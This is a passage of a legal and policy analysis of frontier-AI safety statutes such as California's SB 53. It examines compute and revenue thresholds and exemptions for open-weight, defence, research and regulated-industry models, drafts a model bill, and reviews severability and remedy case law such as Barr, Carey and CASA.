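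A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. An attacker who can retry may not need a reliable model. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and neither result comes close to the billion dollars of damage or 50 casualties in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

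The challenger must also check that the exemption, not the threshold, is what leaves the open model out. Raschka's gallery lists Ergo with 55 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, its initial training would reach 10^26 operations only after about 300 trillion tokens, nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. So Ergo, like Kimi K3, is probably below the American threshold. If a state added an open-weight exemption to a law like SB 53 today, it might exempt hardly any leading open models beyond those the threshold already leaves out. The exemption would leave out more models if the threshold were 10^25, which Kimi K3 probably exceeds.

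Many of the best open models also come from Chinese companies that a state would have trouble fining. A state could attribute that part of the gap to its limited reach, but not the part that involves Amazon.

### The 2025 export rule

The US government once accounted for the lag between open and closed models in a regulation. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. Published weights needed no licence, and neither did any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

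The department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and that the best open models were less advanced than the best closed ones. Export law had also long exempted published technology. Tying the threshold to open models followed from the same reasoning, since stopping a foreign company from buying a model makes little sense when it can download a better one.

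This design addressed the usual complaint about substitutes. As long as the department applied the rule as written, no company could say that it needed a licence for a model while a stronger one was freely available. The licensing threshold would rise as open models improved.

Its weak point was that publishing weights makes them available to the governments the rule was meant to keep them from. A developer that needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign company could post the same weights online without one. The rule worked only if developers of the most powerful models chose to keep them closed. If one of them published a frontier model, the rule would no longer cover any weaker closed model either.

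DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model a week after the rule came out. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier, and *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap on its tests to about that time. The department's factual premise remained true because R1 was still behind, but the gap the department relied on was about four months.

Applied to Raschka's index in December 2026, the same line would release Claude Fable 5 from control, since it scores lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not Fable 5.2. An open model that scored 369 would release both. The result would also depend on the test, since the lag is about twice as long on secret questions as on public ones.

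The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, and no court ruled on the exemption. A challenger would have faced the limits on judicial review of export controls. Those limits would not protect a state that copied the exemption into an ordinary safety law. The state would have to explain why a person needs permission to sell a dangerous model to one customer but not to give it to everyone.

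### Defence and national security

Defence exemptions, like those in SB 53 and the EU AI Act, exist mostly because legislators have limited power over defence, not because the risks differ. Secrecy is another reason, since publishing a safety framework for a military model could reveal its capabilities to an adversary.

Other rules cover part of the risk. American contractors that hold classified information must follow federal security requirements, which should make theft harder. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and before use. The directive was not written to test whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen.

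Outsiders can't easily check how well these rules work, because much of the evidence is secret. This secrecy hurts challengers more than governments, since judges tend to defer to governments on national security. Coenen's equality argument also fails where a state had no power to regulate the federal operations it exempted.

If the only obstacle were its own division of powers, an EU member state would have a weaker excuse than an American state, since Germany could not use that defence for its betting rules. In both the EU and the US, the military exemption is easiest to defend when it covers only uses that are exclusively military, because military secrecy does not justify exempting a version that the public can buy.

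### Academic research

A research exemption usually leaves little uncovered because universities lack the computing. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in practice. A university with 1,000 of these chips would need

10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or nearly eight years, to reach the American threshold. Newer chips would cut this by half or more. Reaching 10^25 would take the same university under ten months, so the research exclusion in the EU AI Act could matter sooner than the university exemption in New York's RAISE Act.

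A university's model can be harder to misuse than a company's, because a model that stays in a laboratory has a few known users, while a commercial model may have hundreds of millions. That difference disappears if the university publishes the weights, as researchers often do. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data and the code. In New York, a court might have to decide whether publishing such a model counts as academic research.

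If the law is about theft or loss of control, having few users reduces the risk much less. A thief needs only one badly protected copy, and a university may have less money for security than a large AI company. Ethics boards don't fill the gap, because they mainly protect research participants.

### Industries with their own regulator

Legislators often exempt banks, hospitals or airlines because another agency already supervises them. This justifies an exemption only if that agency controls the same harm, as with Colorado's allowance for banks and insurers. Aviation authorities already certify the safety of flight software, so a second rule about crashes would add little, and a system that only flies aircraft can't help anyone make a pathogen.

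The reason is much weaker if the agency's job is to protect the industry from attack. American regulators require nuclear plants to defend their computers against hackers, and bank supervisors expect much the same of banks. Those rules treat the plant or bank as a possible victim. If a bank trained a powerful general-purpose model, the rules would do little to stop the bank's customers from using the model to attack someone else.

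Drug companies are an even harder case, because the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medicine is safe and effective, which has little to do with whether the model that designed it could also design a toxin. Exempting drug companies from a law on biological weapons would leave out some of the developers whose work is closest to the danger. SB 53's definition of a foundation model already excludes many specialised biological models, but the law doesn't exempt a drug company that trains a general-purpose model.

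### Which exemptions are easiest to justify

Exemptions for purely federal or military uses are the easiest to defend, because legislators often had no power to regulate those uses. Industry exemptions come next if the industry's own regulator controls the same harm, since that leaves little danger uncovered. A research exemption is easy to defend while universities can't afford frontier training runs, and harder once they can.

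Whether an open-weight exemption can be justified depends heavily on which duty it removes. It is easy to justify exempting developers from paperwork that published weights make unnecessary. Exempting them from misuse testing is harder to justify, because open models have fewer safeguards and trail closed models by only months. The hardest exemption to justify is one for an industry whose regulator deals with a different harm, because the state can't argue that other rules already protect the public, that the risk is lower, or even that the industry's models lag behind.

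| Exemption, from easiest to hardest | Does another rule cover the risk? | Does the exempt group differ in a relevant way? | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusively federal or military use | Partly | In legal status and need for secrecy, but not clearly in risk | Mostly secret |
| Industry regulated for the same harm | Yes | Yes, if the system has one narrow use | The regulator's own safety records |
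| Academic research | Rarely | Yes, while the model stays in the laboratory | Computing costs |
| Open weights, from misuse testing | No | Yes, but a release is permanent and its safeguards are removable | Lags of about 2 to 10 months, mostly for general and cyber abilities |
| Industry regulated for a different harm | No | Usually not | None that would help the state |

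## Draft the threshold, the exemptions and the fallback

The invented bill below, for an American state, combines the two thresholds in California's SB 53 with three exemptions.

1. Anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations must test it for dangerous abilities and publish a safety framework.
2. This Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
3. This Act does not apply to open-weight models.
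4. This Act does not apply to models developed for defence.
5. This Act does not apply to telecommunications companies.

The bill contains no statement of purpose, no reasons for its threshold and exemptions, and no fallback if a court strikes down any part. A judge applying rational-basis review could supply the missing reasons, but one who reviewed the publication duty more strictly would expect the state to provide them.

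### The aim

A drafter should write the aim first, because a court will judge every gap against it. If the aim were "to protect the public from dangerous AI", any dangerous model outside the bill would count as a gap. "To reduce the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models" is easier to defend, because a weak model that helps someone commit a small fraud is then outside the problem the bill addresses.

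The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) comes close to this wording in a finding about harms from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems". But other findings in the act mention protecting consumers, competition and public trust, and a challenger can argue that the act's gaps undermine each of these extra aims. For example, a developer that publishes nothing does little for public trust, even if its models are weak.

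If a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations is among the most capable in the world, leaving it out directly contradicts the narrow aim. The drafter cannot avoid this by defining the aim as preventing harm from models above 10^26 operations, because a judge would see that the aim merely repeats the threshold.

### Clause 1: the compute threshold

A covered developer would argue that some models below 10^26 operations are just as dangerous as its own, and would cite McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's models. The state's best answer would be hazard tests showing that the abilities it fears appear mainly above the threshold. If the tests show otherwise, better wording won't save the number, and the bill needs another way to cover dangerous models:

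> This Act covers a model if (a) its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or (b) the Office designates it because it reached the published score on the Office's test of how much a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Office must exempt a model from (a) if its developer shows that the model falls below that score.

The redraft uses a fixed score instead of a comparison with covered models because a badly designed model like Company C's can exceed the compute threshold and still be useless to an attacker. If the Office could designate any model that matched the weakest covered one, a single model like Company C's would let it designate almost any model.

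Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo recommended a similar pairing in LawAI's comments to the experts advising Newsom, with compute as the first filter and capability tests as a closer measure of risk. A drafter who wants to give officials less discretion could instead add a numerical rule for distilled models. New York's original RAISE Act, according to JD Supra, covered distilled models with computing costs above $5 million.

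### Clause 2: the revenue threshold

The strongest attack on clause 2 is a developer with $400 million in revenue and a model as dangerous as any that the bill covers. Its revenue doesn't make the model safer. The state could answer with figures on what compliance costs a developer of that size. Such figures might justify sparing it an expensive duty, but not a cheap one such as reporting an accident. The redraft therefore reduces the paperwork and keeps the duties that prevent harm:

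> Every developer of a covered model must test it, follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the Office. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million or less may use the Office's short form for its framework. Penalties apply to every developer and rise with revenue.

The last sentence corrects a weakness in SB 53, whose civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### Clause 3: the open-weight exemption

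A challenger would say that clause 3 exempts the models that are hardest to control after release. The state would need tests, preferably with secret questions, showing that no open model yet has the abilities that the bill targets. At the lags measured in 2026, that evidence could be out of date within months. A safer version exempts open developers only from paperwork:

> A developer that publishes a model's weights need not send the Office any document that duplicates what it has published. It must test the model before publishing the weights.

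A legislature that wants a broader exemption could let a regulator narrow it later. Arnold and Bernardo suggested requiring the regulator to show first that open models materially increase a specific risk, that lighter restrictions would not be enough and that the new restriction is narrowly tailored. These conditions would reassure open developers, but by the time the regulator had met them, thousands of people might have copies of the model that prompted the inquiry. The regulator could then restrict only later releases, so even a broad exemption should keep the duty to test before release.

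### Clause 4: the defence exemption

"Developed for defence" could describe a chatbot that a company first built for the army and now sells to everyone. A challenger would point out that the model's origin does not limit who can misuse it. The state's answer would be mostly legal: it has little power over federal operations, and military contracts impose their own security rules. Neither reason applies to the civilian product, so the redraft depends on who can use the model:

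> This Act applies to every version of a model except those that only the armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors can use.

### Clause 5: the favoured industry

Selling phone service doesn't make a company's AI model safer. In an ordinary equal protection case, the state's lawyers might still win by suggesting that telecommunications companies already have a regulator, since a court needs only a conceivable reason. Under stricter review, clause 5 could damage the whole bill, because it suggests that legislators were rewarding an ally. A challenger would compare the clause to Florida's theme-park exemption and look for evidence that a lobbyist asked for it.

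The only good answer would be proof that the telecommunications regulator already controls the same risk. If it does, the bill has no need to name the industry:

> A developer meets a duty in this Act if it meets an equivalent duty, aimed at the same harm, under another law that the Office has listed.

SB 53 has a clause like this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept reports made under a federal rule if that rule is at least substantially equivalent and addresses catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted version of SB 315, also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. Developers in any industry can use such a clause.

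### Costs of each drafting option

| Option | Benefit to the state | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow aim | Fewer exempt models are comparable | A highly capable exempt model contradicts the aim |
| Findings that explain each line | The court sees the legislature's own reasons | Findings go out of date and can contain damaging admissions |
| Capability trigger beside compute | Covers dangerous models with small training runs | Vagueness, and developers can prepare a model for the test |
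| Rebuttable presumption | Releases harmless models above the threshold | Does nothing about dangerous ones below it |
| Power to designate | Reaches individual models below the threshold | Delegation, and complaints about selective use |
| Scheduled review | Supports the claim that the law is a first step | An ignored recommendation becomes evidence |
| Lighter duties instead of exemption | Makes the gap smaller | The state must defend the line between the tiers |
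| Reports to the government | Less forced publication | Still compels speech, and does not inform the public |

Findings are the easiest option, yet the Illinois act has none and goes straight from its title to its definitions. The state's lawyers will have to look for reasons in committee records or sponsors' speeches. A useful finding would give its evidence and date, such as "As of March 2027, no model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has reached the published score." Both a challenger and a legislature revising the law could check that sentence. A general statement that large models are dangerous wouldn't help much under strict scrutiny.

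A capability trigger makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law applies. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns a model's test score only afterwards. A published cutoff score gives clearer notice than a phrase such as "advanced capabilities", and the law can delay the duties until some weeks after designation. If the Office publishes the test questions, developers can train a model to fail them, but if it keeps them secret, a developer may complain that it cannot check the result.

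A power to designate raises the question of how much lawmaking a legislature can hand to an official. State courts differ, but generally expect the legislature to make the main policy choice and give the official a standard to apply. Legislators who worry about overreach can leave the power out, as California's did in the final version of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

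Arnold and Bernardo would keep the power but limit it with a purpose clause. In their example, an official could extend the law only to models that are ahead of all earlier ones in some field or that substantially increase a named harm. That limit also matters for free speech, because an official with no standard to follow could designate a company because of what it had said about the government. Even with a standard, a designated developer may ask why the Office did not designate a similar model, so the Office should publish its reasons for each decision.

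A right to rebut the presumption would take up the regulator's time, because almost every developer has reason to try. Arnold and Bernardo also suggested releasing a model from the rules if it has been in use for months without contributing to the risk, or if people have stopped using it. The legislature would have to choose who decides, what proof the developer needs and whether the release is permanent. A temporary release is safer, because new software tools can make an old model more dangerous.

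The states have chosen different review schedules. California's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act calls for yearly reports from January 1, 2028. In Illinois, the first report is due by January 1, 2029, two years after the law takes effect. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations when the Illinois law takes effect would need 10^24 by the time of that report.

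A legislature could avoid both delay and delegation by writing changes to the threshold into the statute. For example, the statute could halve the threshold every January unless the legislature votes otherwise. But if progress in training methods slowed, the law would soon cover many weak models.

Reporting to the government can replace some publication. Under SB 53, large developers confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Each year the office publishes anonymized, combined information about safety incidents. The state thus informs the public in its own words, though outsiders cannot check an individual developer's report.

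The Ninth Circuit held in the *NetChoice* case about children's privacy that keeping a report confidential doesn't remove the First Amendment problem if the law requires companies to give opinions in it. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's position on contested issues. Asking developers to list the tests they ran and the scores follows that advice better than asking them to explain how dangerous their model is. The California State Assembly described SB 53 as setting no particular standards for the disclosures, only requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Leaving developers that freedom helps California's defence, though an explanation still requires more judgment than a list of scores.

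### Striking the exemption and widening the rule

Suppose legislators pass the original five clauses, and a developer proves that the exemption for telecommunications companies is unconstitutional. A court could free the developer from its duties or extend them to telecommunications companies. Under severance, a court removes the invalid part of a law while the rest stays in force. If the invalid part is an exemption, removing it makes the law broader.

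This happened in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Since 1991, federal law had banned almost all robocalls (calls that a machine dials or that play a recording) to mobile phones. In 2015 Congress exempted calls made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political groups that wanted to make robocalls sued, and six justices agreed that the exemption violated the First Amendment. But seven justices thought the right remedy was to remove the exemption, so the ban now covered the debt collectors too and the political groups still could not make their calls.

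Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for three justices on this point, relied on a severability clause that had been in the Communications Act since 1934. He added that courts presume an invalid provision is severable even without such a clause. The ban had worked for more than 20 years before Congress added the exemption, so it could work without the exemption.

The political groups also argued, more ambitiously, that the exemption showed Congress no longer cared much about privacy, its reason for the whole ban. Kavanaugh acknowledged some force in this but rejected it, because the exemption covered only a "slice" of robocalls and Congress could care about both privacy and collecting debts. He contrasted the ban with restrictions "littered with exceptions that substantially negate" them. The invented bill leaves out smaller developers, open models, defence models and a whole industry, so it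 is closer to that description than the robocall law was.

Justice Neil Gorsuch would have barred the government from enforcing the ban against the political groups. He asked what the point of a long lawsuit was "if the prize for winning is no relief at all". He also objected that the Court had outlawed the debt collectors' business without hearing from them, and that a right to free speech should not lead to less speech. Kavanaugh replied that the injury was unequal treatment, which the ruling had cured. He said debt collectors should not be liable for calls they made while the exemption was in force.

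### When the whole rule falls

In *Carey v. Brown* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois ban on picketing outside homes because it exempted labour disputes. The ruling left the protesters free to picket instead of extending the ban to everyone. But a legislature can undo such a victory by removing the exemption. Brookfield, Wisconsin, passed a similar ban that also exempted labour picketing. After its attorney advised that *Carey* probably made the ban invalid, the town replaced it with a ban on picketing outside any home, which the Court upheld in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988).

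Sometimes a court has no exemption to remove. California's law on violent video games failed entirely in *Brown*, partly because it left out cartoons and other media. No clause exempted cartoons, so judges could have closed the gap only by writing a new law about a different subject.

A compute threshold creates the same difficulty. If a court removed the words "with more than 10^26 operations" from clause 1, the invented bill would cover every AI model that a large company trains, even a simple spam filter. A judge cannot choose a new number, so the court would probably strike down the duties. A judge could easily remove clause 3 or clause 5, however. Removing clause 4 might extend the bill to federal operations that the state has no power to regulate, and Kavanaugh recognised that a separate constitutional barrier of this kind can prevent a court from extending a burden.

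Revenue thresholds are harder to classify as exception or rule. Kavanaugh mentioned "knotty questions about what is the exception and what is the rule" but did not have to answer them. He also left open how severance works for state laws, which is a question of state law. California courts ask whether the invalid part is grammatically separable, whether the remainder can function, and whether the legislature would have wanted the remainder on its own.

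If a court deleted the revenue condition from SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, the definition would still make sense, and every frontier developer would owe the heavier duties. But the state justifies the revenue threshold with the legislature's finding about sparing smaller companies, and a challenger could use the same finding to argue that the legislature would not have wanted the broader law. If the court agreed, it would have to strike down the heavier duties instead of extending them.

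### Severability and fallback clauses

SB 53 has a severability clause that preserves provisions and applications that can take effect without the invalid part. The Illinois act also has severability provisions, according to BillTrack50. Such clauses direct a court to save what it can, but they do not specify how the law should apply to a smaller developer if the court strikes down the revenue threshold.

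A fallback clause does. It sets out a second rule that takes effect if a court strikes down the first. Congress used one in a 1985 law on budget deficits, which provided another procedure for spending cuts in case the courts rejected the main one. The Supreme Court did reject it in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the other procedure took over. For the redrafted AI bill, a fallback clause might read:

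> If a final judgment holds an exemption or lighter duty invalid, the full duty applies after 180 days to those who relied on it. Nobody is liable for relying on it before then. If a final judgment holds the 10^26 threshold invalid, this Act covers only the models that the Office designates. This clause does not extend the Act to federal operations.

The 180-day period gives exempt developers the notice that Gorsuch thought the debt collectors lacked. If a challenge to the compute threshold succeeds, the third sentence keeps part of the bill in force, unless the court also objects to the Office's power to designate.

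Legislators may find a fallback clause hard to accept. Some may support the bill only because it spares smaller companies, and the clause would burden those companies if a court struck down the revenue threshold. These legislators might prefer a nonseverability clause, under which the duties end if the exemption does. In Kavanaugh's view, courts should follow either kind of clause except in extraordinary circumstances. But with a nonseverability clause, a successful challenge to any one exemption could bring down the whole law.

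### Who benefits from an injunction

A developer that defeats a duty in federal court may win relief only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), three trial judges had blocked an executive order for everyone. The order denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may give each plaintiff complete relief but may not extend it to everyone else in the same position.

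If one large developer won an injunction against SB 53's framework duty, California could therefore keep enforcing the duty against the others. They would have a favourable precedent, which would bind federal trial judges in California if it came from the Ninth Circuit, but each developer might still have to sue. SCOTUSblog explains that complete relief for a plaintiff sometimes benefits other people too, as when a court orders a nuisance to stop. This is unlikely to help the other developers, because a court can easily lift a publication duty for one company alone.

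Class actions remain possible, but a class must have too many members for all of them to practically join the suit, and about a dozen large developers are probably too few. A trade association could sue for its members, though the Supreme Court did not decide in *CASA* whether an association can obtain relief for members it has not identified. The decision does not limit state courts, and it left open whether a federal court can set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

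The ruling is hard to reconcile with severance. Suppose a trial judge holds that only the exemption for telecommunications companies is invalid, and so refuses to free a developer from its duties. Those companies are not parties, so they could dispute the judge's decision if the state later tried to enforce the duties against them. Until then, the developer might have neither an injunction nor equal treatment. The developer should ask the judge to lift its duties until the state applies them to the exempt companies as well.

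### Remedies in the EU

When an EU court annuls a measure, it can keep some of the measure's effects in force. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled a regulation that had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The Court can do the same when it declares legislation invalid on a question referred by a national court. Even if the Court struck down the AI Act's 10^25 presumption, it could leave it in force while lawmakers chose a replacement.

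The Court has also widened a rule by removing an exemption. A 2004 directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states grant indefinite exemptions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court held the exemption invalid from December 21, 2012, which gave insurers nearly 22 months to change their prices. The Belgian consumer association behind the case wanted the broader rule, unlike the political groups in *Barr*, which wanted the rule they challenged struck down.

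A challenger to a member state's law may do better, at least for a while. Austria gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. In *Cresco Investigation* (2019), the Court held that other employees were entitled to the same benefit until Austria changed the law. Austria then abolished the holiday. If a national AI law unfairly left a company out of an exemption, the company could argue that it should have the exemption until the legislature acts. But *Cresco* concerned discrimination between employees, and a court might not extend it to companies under a safety law.

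### Whether it is still worth suing

Suppose that complying with the invented bill costs Company A $10 million a year, and that making its exempt rival comply would be worth $2 million a year to A. A lawsuit would cost A $5 million. If A has a 20 percent chance of ending the duty and a 30 percent chance of ending only the exemption, its expected yearly gain is

(0.2 × $10 million) + (0.3 × $2 million) = $2.6 million.

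The expected gain would cover the cost of the lawsuit in about two years. If a fallback clause meant that a victory would only broaden the rule, A would have a 50 percent chance of a benefit worth $2 million a year. Its expected gain would fall to $1 million a year, and covering the cost would take five years.

A company that mainly wants to escape the duty should therefore challenge the duty itself or the compute threshold, because a court cannot easily cure a defect in either by extending the duty to others. The company can still cite the exemptions as evidence that the state doesn't take the danger seriously. But the political groups in *Barr* tried this, and the Court treated their case as one about unequal treatment anyway.

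A company has more reason to challenge an exemption if a competitor is exempt. Justice Kavanaugh gave this as a reason to expect lawsuits even when the likely remedy is a broader rule. The state cannot have the case dismissed merely because a broader rule would leave the plaintiff's own duties unchanged. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), a case about magazine taxes, because accepting it would protect underinclusive laws from challenge.

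Lower penalties also give a developer less reason to spend millions on a constitutional case. New York's 2026 amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Under *CASA*, an injunction won by one developer may not protect its competitors, so a developer is less likely to wait for a competitor to sue. Winning is also more valuable, because the winner could be free of a duty that its rivals still have.

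Exempt companies should watch these cases. If a court removed clause 5, a telecommunications company above both thresholds would go from having no duties to having all of them, while the developer that sued would have the same duties as before. The telecommunications company would have good reason to ask to join the lawsuit and defend its exemption.
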